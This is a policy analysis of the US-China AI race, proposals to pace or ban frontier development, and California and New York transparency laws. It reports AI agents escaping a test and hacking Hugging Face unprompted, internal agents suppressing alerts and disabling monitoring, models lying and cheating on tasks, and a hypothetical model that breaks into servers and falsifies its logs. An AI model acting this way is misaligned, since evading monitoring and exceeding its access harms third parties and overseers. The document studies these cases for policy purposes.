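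If American companies tested each new model for six months longer before releasing it, Chinese developers would get new models to learn from roughly six months later, and the gap might hardly change. Restricting the compute or automation that American companies use for research would reduce the lead but, according to the article, probably not eliminate it. These arguments are good support for compatibility in the looser sense, though by the article's own account, evidence on distillation is scarce.

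Stopping distillation, as IFP and Anthropic want to do, would weaken this argument. It would lengthen the US lead, but an American slowdown would then do less to slow China.

Another difficulty is that chip controls work gradually, because Chinese companies keep the chips they already have. Amodei worries about the next 6 to 12 months, and a slowdown that began immediately would have to rely mostly on the lead the US already has.

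### Whether the rules or the evidence changed

Between 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic went from asking for disclosure to proposing speed limits. People who expect mild rules to become strict ones can cite this change and Amodei's remark in June that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible". Anyone who accepted disclosure in 2025 as a lasting compromise has some reason to feel misled.

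But the timing suggests that Amodei was responding to events. He asked for binding tests two months after Mythos appeared, and for a slowdown two months after the attack on Hugging Face. The state laws did not require OpenAI to report the attack, so this was not the case feared earlier, in which an agency collects accident reports and uses them to ask for more power.

Amodei's evidence is uneven. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, investigated the attack, so that part doesn't depend on a company with a stake in the outcome. His claim that AI progress has accelerated drastically is harder to check. IFP notes that Anthropic's own measurements suggest a faster trend since Mythos, while the research group Epoch AI's measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. A reader could reasonably accept his case for watching companies more closely without being convinced that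 AI is improving as fast as he says.

Amodei's June essay describes when stricter measures might become necessary, but not when the government should remove them. If he also named findings that would justify looser rules, readers could more easily tell whether the rules would follow the evidence or only get stricter. A law could provide for removal by expiring after a few years unless Congress renewed it.

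### What Anthropic stands to gain

Anthropic already publishes safety policies, tests its models with outsiders and has evaluators working inside the company. A law requiring the same of everyone would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a competitor that had done none of this. Chip controls and limits on distillation would also hold back its Chinese competitors. A May 2026 opinion piece in The Daily Wire accuses Anthropic of using export controls as a "rhetorical cudgel" to justify rules that would entrench its position. The 2028 paper, published that month, proposes no such rules, but Anthropic published its plan for mandatory testing a month later.

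The slowdown invites more suspicion. Dave Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. If all companies slowed down together, the leader would probably stay in front. Amodei himself says that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". According to the New Indian Express commentary, his plan would also need an exemption from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from agreeing to limit output.

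Karpf thinks Amodei is right about the dangers of a commercial race but wrong to let the industry police itself. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) explains that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, which Anthropic's evaluators cannot. Mowshowitz adds that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Both criticisms are reasons to prefer a law to a voluntary commitment.

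Anthropic's interest is a reason to check its claims with people who don't sell AI models, though it doesn't make them false. Some of its proposals, such as keeping companies liable for harm and letting states add stricter rules, would expose Anthropic too to lawsuits and extra costs. IFP, which doesn't develop models, also recommends both transparency and chip controls. Its fifth criterion is a useful test of any rule. For example, the largest companies could easily afford a fixed fee of $50 million for each safety review, but the fee could keep a new competitor out.

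### Whether seeking a lead provokes the race

In his November essay, Amodei writes that a company trying to set an example on safety has more influence when it is ahead, but he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks this makes Anthropic's strategy a bad tradeoff, because other companies copy its speed as well as its safety practices, and he considers even those practices badly inadequate.

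Countries may respond in the same way. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Amodei gave Chinese leaders cause for alarm in June when he wrote that a country three years behind in AI could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. A government that believed this would spend heavily to avoid falling that far behind.

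China's first public response was hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state newspaper *Global Times* described the September plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

The New Indian Express commentary supports this worry with a mathematical model from researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. The model has two competitors, and its outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the prize, how sure they are that the prize exists, and how much harm a loss of control would do. In one case the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but a shortage of chips doesn't stop it. A bigger prize also leaves less room for any agreement, so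 politicians who say that the winner of AI wins everything may be making one harder to reach.

The results of a model like this depend on its assumptions about how Chinese leaders reason, which may be wrong. China also had reasons to race before anyone in Washington proposed a two-year lead. Anthropic notes that Beijing launched its main programmes to build a domestic chip industry years before the United States restricted chip sales. American restraint might not have prevented the competition, though American controls may have intensified it.

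Supporters of a lead reply that it gives the United States leverage, because China has more reason to negotiate when it is behind. But using leverage usually requires offering something in return. Amodei wants to pursue talks while "holding the line on export controls", which rules out the concession China might value most. His June essay suggests a different offer, a coalition of democracies that share chips with one another and gradually admit countries that meet their standards. Those standards include giving up AI-powered repression, so the Chinese government would have to change how it rules before getting the chips.

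## The case for slowing or ending the race

People who want to slow or end the race tend to combine three claims: that the United States and China are not running the same race, that talk of a race helps create one, and that winning is worthless if nobody can control what the winner builds. These claims sometimes conflict. Someone who expects AI to change the world over several decades has little reason to ban superintelligence now, while those who want a ban usually believe a dangerous race is well under way.

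### Whether China is in the same race

American politicians often describe the race as a sprint to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most mental tasks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke dispute this in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025). They write that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is near, that China's leaders have not made it a national goal, and that nobody has seen signs of a giant state project to build it. The government mainly wants businesses to use AI.

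Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that AI+, China's main plan for applying the technology, does not mention AGI, and that the five-year plan of March 2026 includes only a promise to "explore development paths" for it. The government also has not brought the country's computing power under central control, as a serious state effort would require. The two articles are not independent evidence, since Ó hÉigeartaigh also worked on the research behind the Transformer article. But Kyle Chan reaches a similar view in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

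This evidence is stronger about the Chinese government than about Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, although they have far less money to spend on it. Their models trail American ones by months regardless of Beijing's plans, and the speed-first argument requires only that they keep advancing. Chinese leaders also care about the competition. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, quotes Xi Jinping urging China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, a speaker named Edelman says that people in both countries see a race and use the idea for their own purposes.

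Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the real race to AGI is between American companies. If so, Congress could relieve much of the pressure to race with a rule that bound all of them equally. The rule would not need China's consent, though the American lead might still shrink while it was in force.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI was not an arms race. In October 2025 he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AI took up only about 1% of the American defence budget, and that armed forces were competing over who could learn to use it best. He still thinks the competition is dangerous. Each side may hand decisions to machines because the other side's machines are faster, and a war could then escalate as suddenly as automated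 trading can crash a stock market. He also warns that rivals who believe they are in an arms race may cut corners on testing.

Other critics of the sprint want a longer contest instead. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) recommends a "diffusion marathon", in which the United States would try to spread AI through its economy better than China does. That is a reason to care less about a few months' lead in models, but not to slow down.

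### Ding's criticism of Anthropic

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, applies this long view to Anthropic's paper on 2028. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, he attributes seven unfounded assumptions to the company:

1. AI will transform the world within two years, so only actions taken in that time will decide the competition. Ding notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected this in 2026 or 2027, and says that people in the field have been promising AGI in two years since at least 2017.
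2. New abilities will spread almost at once. Anthropic thinks a government could put a new military capability into the field within weeks. Ding has studied more than ten technologies of similar breadth and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, mostly by improving communications, transport and logistics.
3. China will win on adoption if its models are nearly as good. Ding replies that Chinese businesses lag in cloud computing, and that China is worse than the United States at sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian and military bodies.
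4. The only possible futures are American leadership and authoritarian dominance. Ding thinks Chinese AI would no more spread repression than the internet spread democracy. He adds that the two countries' technologies are mixed together already, since the American company Perplexity offers its customers a Chinese model.
5. If a Chinese developer had built Claude Mythos Preview, the Communist Party would have had it first. Ding sees "some validity" in this, because China has rules on reporting software flaws to the government, but it is unclear whom they cover.
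6. Chinese developers depend on large-scale distillation. Ding offers no evidence that they don't. He warns that broad measures against distillation could hurt American developers, and he considers Anthropic a poor complainant after it paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated books.
7. A close race makes developers less responsible. Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead would be safer. He says that tighter chip controls would undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic wants, a cost that might be worth paying but that the company should acknowledge.

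Much of this depends on timing. Chip controls hold China back now but may push it to build its own chip industry, which makes them less worthwhile if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power. Ding discusses the possibility of AI rapidly improving itself, though one reader replied under the post that he barely considers it. He uses the example of three OpenAI engineers who had AI write all of their code. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up its bad work, and they had to reorganise their jobs around supervising it. He reasons that a whole economy or army would need much longer to adjust.

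That is plausible for factories and offices but less so for hacking, because an attacker does not have to reorganise an economy. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about two months after Ding's post, without being asked to. Scharre expects most military change to take decades, but he also thinks militaries will adopt AI fastest in cyberwarfare, since it already takes place on computers. Anthropic could therefore be wrong about how fast AI is adopted in general and still be right to worry about the first country to get a powerful hacking model.

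Anthropic's case for chip controls does not depend entirely on a two-year window either. In an interview published before Ding wrote, ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, the company's Tarun Chhabra wanted to keep American chips out of Chinese data centres to help the US compete in distribution and adoption as well as at the frontier. He expected hardware to remain an American advantage for several years. This partly answers Ding's point about timing, but not the one about how the controls affect cooperation.

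### How talk of a race could create one

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, describes how fear of losing the race could lead to conflict. American officials come to believe that the first country with AGI will gain a decisive advantage, and they restrict China's access to chips. Chinese officials learn of this belief. As companies approach AGI, neither government can tell how close the other is, so one may attack the other's data centres to avoid finding out too late. China might also move against Taiwan, which makes American companies' most advanced chips.

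The idea of a race is useful to companies. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign against a California bill on safety testing, warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

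But none of this shows that American talk changes what China does. The most direct evidence in Transformer's account is a remark by a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai, who said that the opening of the American AI Action Plan, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right that China still wasn't racing to AGI when they wrote, eight years of American talk had not produced that race. Transformer's claim that the prophecy could fulfill itself is easier to defend than the Cairo Review essay's view that it already is.

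### If nobody can control the winner's AI

The strongest demand for a halt comes from people who think a superintelligent system would escape its makers' control, in which case it would not matter which country built it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies this danger, wants governments to prevent the creation of such systems. Four of its researchers, including Scher and Abecassis, explain why in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

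Advocates of slowing or ending the race point out that developers make AI by training it, which adjusts billions of weights, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read those weights well enough to know why a model made a choice or to give it a particular goal. Models already lie to users and cheat on tasks despite their developers' efforts. A system much more capable than people might pursue goals of its own, and people might not get a second chance to correct it.

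Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance unacceptable. The respondents' estimates are opinions about something that has never happened, so they show serious concern but do not measure the risk.

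How much a US lead matters depends on whether careful development lowers the risk of losing control of superintelligence. If any country that builds it with current methods will lose control, a lead doesn't help. If instead a careful developer would lose control one time in ten and a hasty one three times in ten, both risks would be terrible, but it would still matter who got there first. The case for an American lead depends on care making a difference like this, and on American developers being the careful ones.

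More than 50,000 people have signed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can proceed safely and strong public support for doing so.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Many people who build AI have signed a milder statement, "Pacing the Frontier", the letter to which IFP's report responds. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reported that 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published the letter on 28 July 2026. The signatories included Dario Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and senior staff at Google DeepMind.

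An early count, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, found 546 signers at Anthropic (about 10% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 at Google (about 2%). Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

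The signers fear that AI will soon automate AI research and that progress will then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing this work. They do not yet ask anyone to slow down, or ask the United States to act alone. They believe competitive pressure stops any single company or country from slowing down alone. The US government had already shown that it could delay American models. Anthropic had suspended two of its own for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). The signers also want a way to slow developers in other countries.

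This caution made the letter easy to sign. A company can endorse it without giving up much, because it sets no level of danger at which anyone should use the tools. The signers disagree about what should come next. In comments that Mowshowitz collects, one OpenAI employee opposes stopping AI, while another, Micah Carroll, thinks the world may soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

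Nate Soares of MIRI considers the letter too soft. He writes that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed similarly about its safety. Mowshowitz replies that fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter, and that people who disagree about the danger can still agree to prepare for it.

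### An agreement to prevent superintelligence

Scher and colleagues propose much stricter rules than any the letter mentions. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would start at a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The 100,000 chips that would take almost twelve days to reach California's threshold would reach the ban's threshold in less than three hours. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow.

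To enforce this, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Governments would search for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips outside monitored facilities. At the same speed per chip, 16 chips would take about two years to reach the banned amount of computation. In the monitored facilities, inspectors with physical access would check whether chips were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones.

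Limits on chips would not be enough, because training methods keep improving. By one estimate, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 unmonitored chips could train it in a week.

The agreement would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. The proposal estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence and whistleblower programmes. The ban might last for decades.

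The paper lists the agreement's drawbacks, including that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Much of that lead comes from having more chips, and under the agreement extra chips would no longer help anyone train a better model. American companies could keep using the models they already had. The paper argues that the loss is acceptable because racing to superintelligence is more dangerous. It also acknowledges that there is not yet the political will for an agreement.

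### Cheating, authoritarian power and lost benefits

One objection to an agreement is that China or the United States would cheat. Scher and colleagues answer that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide, and that large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet. They do not trust governments to declare their chips voluntarily, since each would assume the other was holding some back. They concede that it is hard to predict how well detection would work, and that leaders might have to choose between tolerating a secret project and abandoning the agreement.

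A country could also break the agreement openly. Because the plan leaves existing chips in use, a violator might be able to build superintelligence quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could delay a violator by a decade or more, but people would lose today's AI too. Keeping the chips makes the agreement easier to accept but riskier to enforce. The plan instead relies on inspections, sanctions and, if those fail, other means of disrupting a violator's project.

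Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI. Werbach sees common ground between the United States and China in preventing AI from acting in ways its makers did not intend. But he points out that many dangerous abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws, are also valuable to militaries and spies, and he expects neither country to give them up.

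Another objection is that the plan would help authoritarian governments, since a state that monitors computing and tracks researchers could abuse those powers. The paper argues that the current path is worse because whoever controlled a superintelligence, possibly as few as one to ten people, might hold more power than any government in history. It suggests narrow legal powers and international checks to limit abuse. The comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is a realistic prospect. Someone who shares Ding's doubts about the timing would be accepting surveillance now to prevent something that may be far off.

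The authors also accept that the world would lose some benefits of better AI. They would exempt safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars and keep current models available, but a general model that might speed up medical research would have to wait. This loss would grow the longer the ban lasted. They say five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they call it an irresponsible gamble to count on AI to solve the safety problem sooner. Amodei, by contrast, hopes an extra year or two of research on today's models could help a great deal.

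### Which smaller measures would help

Most of these critics would accept transparency as a first step. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the letter, wants developers to disclose more about training, internal use, the pace of progress and their safeguards, because voters cannot make decisions about AI without that information. He adds that transparency alone cannot solve an international race. Scher and colleagues also propose starting with transparency and confidence-building between countries, then adding stricter limits as political support grows.

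They consider several other measures inadequate by themselves. Licences and safety standards would not prevent a disaster if regulators, like developers, don't know how to make a superintelligence safe. Better defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons would help, but some attacks may be so cheap to launch that they can't be stopped. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even a pause by both countries might last only a couple of years before a developer elsewhere reached the frontier.

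In September 2026, state lawmakers asked the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties could verify. Their appeal, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), says the agreement should supplement government action because AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act.

The critics disagree most about openness and chips. The Cairo Review essay calls for direct talks between the two governments, a place for Chinese companies in industry safety groups, looser controls on some chips, and eventually the release of all model weights. Under MIRI's plan, the coalition would impose strict chip controls on countries that stayed outside the agreement. Releasing all weights would also weaken that plan, because inspectors watching for large training runs would not see people running copies on their own machines.

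## What transparency laws require of AI developers

Supporters of a US lead and most critics of the race would accept disclosure, and two states have passed laws requiring it. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect a year later. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. By then legislators had made it much more like California's law. They had also dropped a requirement to hire third-party auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

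SB 53 follows a principle that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls "trust but verify". Developers write their own safety rules and disclose what they do, and officials check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues much as Amodei did for starting with disclosure because it supplies evidence for later rules. One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

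The table compares the California Legislature's text with the amended New York one, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Same |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Same |
| Report on a new model | By the day of release | Same |
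| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

### The published safety framework

A large frontier developer must publish a framework on its website that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. Both laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

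- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it does in response, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

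Leading developers had frameworks before these laws, but they could ignore an inconvenient promise or quietly rewrite it. Now they must follow their own frameworks and may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance.

The laws let each company decide what to promise. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* lists independent assessments as something a framework must include, but the law only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" using third parties. A developer could apparently comply by writing that it rarely uses them. New York requires a description "in detail", which may make such a thin answer harder to defend.

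### A report with each new model

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report need only list the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may put all this in a system card, the technical document that many already publish with a new model.

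These reports let customers, researchers and officials see whether a company applied its framework to a particular model. But outsiders may not see a report until release day, when it is too late to object. Companies don't have to publish a report for a model they use only internally.

Large developers send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. California's summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, and New York's go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. These summaries matter more as developers use unreleased models to build the next ones, because the most capable system may be one the public has never seen.

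### Incident reports

A company that has had an accident has an obvious reason to keep quiet, so both laws require frontier developers of any size to report a "critical safety incident" to the same state offices. The term covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
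3. A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

The report only has to give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The different deadlines are a mild example of the patchwork of state laws that Sacks complains about. Both states require the same information, so a developer that reports within 72 hours satisfies both. Each state may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule.

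Although smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, the fines in the table apply only to large ones.

### Protection for employees

Staff may be the only people who know that a published framework is inaccurate. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts, policies or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who reports through it monthly updates, and share the reports with directors and officers quarterly.

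If an employee sues over a dismissal and shows that reporting contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who found a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

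The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists these protections as part of SB 53 but not of New York's RAISE Act. The New York law instead requires large developers to register every two years, name their main owners and contacts, and pay for the office that supervises them.

### Specifications of intended behaviour

Both states require a statement of a model's "intended uses", but neither requires a behaviour specification, which sets out how the model should act, whose instructions take priority and what it should refuse to do. A statement of intended uses is much less informative. It might list "writing and testing software", for example, without including a rule such as "never use a password without its owner's permission".

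OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily publish specifications of how their models should behave, and IFP wants a federal law to require them. When a model does harm, outsiders can use its specification to see whether the model broke its developer's rules, followed a bad rule or met a situation that no rule covered. Outsiders also need test results and incident reports, because a specification can't show that training taught the model to follow the rules.

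The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, including a specification of how the model should behave. They must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The code requires more detail than the American laws but less public disclosure, since much of the information goes only to the regulator. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* nonetheless describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

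### A model breaks into another company's servers

Suppose that on the morning of Monday 1 March 2027, a large frontier developer discovers that an unreleased model escaped from a test over the weekend. The model used a stolen password to enter another company's servers and copied some files, but nobody was injured.

The developer's duties depend on whether the break-in was a critical safety incident, and it probably wasn't. Nobody tampered with the model's weights, nobody was injured, and the damage is far below $1 billion. The break-in could still qualify if the model deceived its developer, but exploiting a software flaw is not clearly deception. If the model also falsified its logs to hide the break-in, it probably did deceive the developer, who would still have to judge whether this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

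If the developer concludes that the incident doesn't qualify, neither law's incident rule requires it to tell anyone, including the company whose files the model copied, though other laws, such as those on data breaches, might require disclosure. If the developer concludes that it does qualify, it must tell New York by the morning of Thursday 4 March and California by 16 March. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so it would not cover a model built and tested entirely elsewhere.

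The 24-hour rule might not apply even if the servers belonged to a hospital and patients were in danger, because it covers only critical safety incidents. On a literal reading, a loss of control that only threatens a few patients isn't a critical safety incident until somebody is hurt. Unless the model had also deceived its developer in the required way, neither law would require the developer to warn the authorities before anyone was hurt.

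Very little becomes public in any of these cases. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Their offices will give legislators only anonymised, combined information once a year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. If the developer later releases the model, the break-in might appear in the risk summary published with it. An employee on the safety team could also go to California's attorney general.

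OpenAI's models did something similar when they attacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The public still learned of the attack because Hugging Face detected and announced it (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July.

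A later disclosure comes closer to the legal definition. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says that in early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This could count as deception that materially increased catastrophic risk, but OpenAI makes that judgment first and may have reasons to decide otherwise.

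### Compliance since January 2026

Outsiders have done little to check whether developers follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes this partly to how new most frameworks are, how little information is public and the lack of standard external audits.

In a framework published in May 2026, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assigning it one of three tiers for each. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, found no tiers in the reports on GPT-5.6's preview, GPT-5.6 itself or GPT-6 Astra, and alleges that OpenAI broke California's AI safety law at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

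OpenAI said it was confident it complied. It had assessed the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under a different document, its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to the Midas Project, that document doesn't include an assessment of loss of control. The case resembles Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic's two frameworks. It is easy to verify that the tiers are missing, but a court would have to decide whether their absence breaks the law.

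California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, though apparently not for breaking SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, Bonta wants $2,500 per violation and a court order for monitoring and secure test environments. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. SB 53 allows much larger fines but doesn't provide for court orders of this kind against a developer.

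The suit suggests that the state has learned little about accidents through SB 53. Bonta's office counts at least 80 incidents at OpenAI. It opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena, but it says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

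OpenAI replies that it has published a detailed technical report and an independent one, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states with similar demands.

### Whether disclosure helps Chinese developers

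Neither law requires a developer to publish its training data, its model's design or its training methods. This weakens one objection to the laws, that Chinese developers will learn from the disclosures. They would mostly learn which dangers American companies test for and what precautions they take. If they copied the precautions, Americans would be safer too.

Developers can also remove information without asking the state first if that is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full version for five years.

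This protects secrets so well that companies redacting too much may be a greater danger than secrets leaking. A company could label an embarrassing test result a trade secret, and readers could not tell. But the unredacted version would still exist if the attorney general went to court.

The objection is stronger against laws that require developers to disclose technical details. In December 2025 xAI sued over a different California law, which, unlike SB 53, requires developers to describe their training data. In its complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

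Leaks are more likely to come from the confidential reports. Foreign intelligence services would want a summary of the risks from an unreleased model that automates AI research, and from 2027 two state offices will hold such summaries. Both states must limit who can see them, but neither law sets a technical standard for protecting them. Improving security at these offices, or replacing them with a single federal office, would reduce the risk of leaks while still giving officials the same information.

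A related complaint is that the rules mainly burden American companies. Neither law exempts foreign developers, but DeepSeek's R1 used about one twenty-fifth of the computation that SB 53 sets as the threshold for a frontier model. Newer Chinese models may cross that threshold, though a state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States. This unevenness would matter much less for a rule that requires a report than for one that delayed development.

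### Whether the paperwork changes conduct

The other main objection is that developers will produce documents and carry on as before. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* similarly argues that the rules companies and senators proposed in September 2026 concern organisational procedures, while the attack on Hugging Face resulted from engineering decisions about how to isolate and test a dangerous model. The same criticism applies to SB 53. The law had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents escaped, and two months before the escape OpenAI had published a framework that named loss of control as a risk.

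Supporters can reply that disclosure changes conduct indirectly, by making broken promises visible. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its promise about risk tiers only because the promise was public. But visibility may not be enough without enforcement. The maximum fine in California is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any large frontier developer. If the attorney general ignores one company's clear departures from its framework, others may conclude that they can safely ignore theirs.

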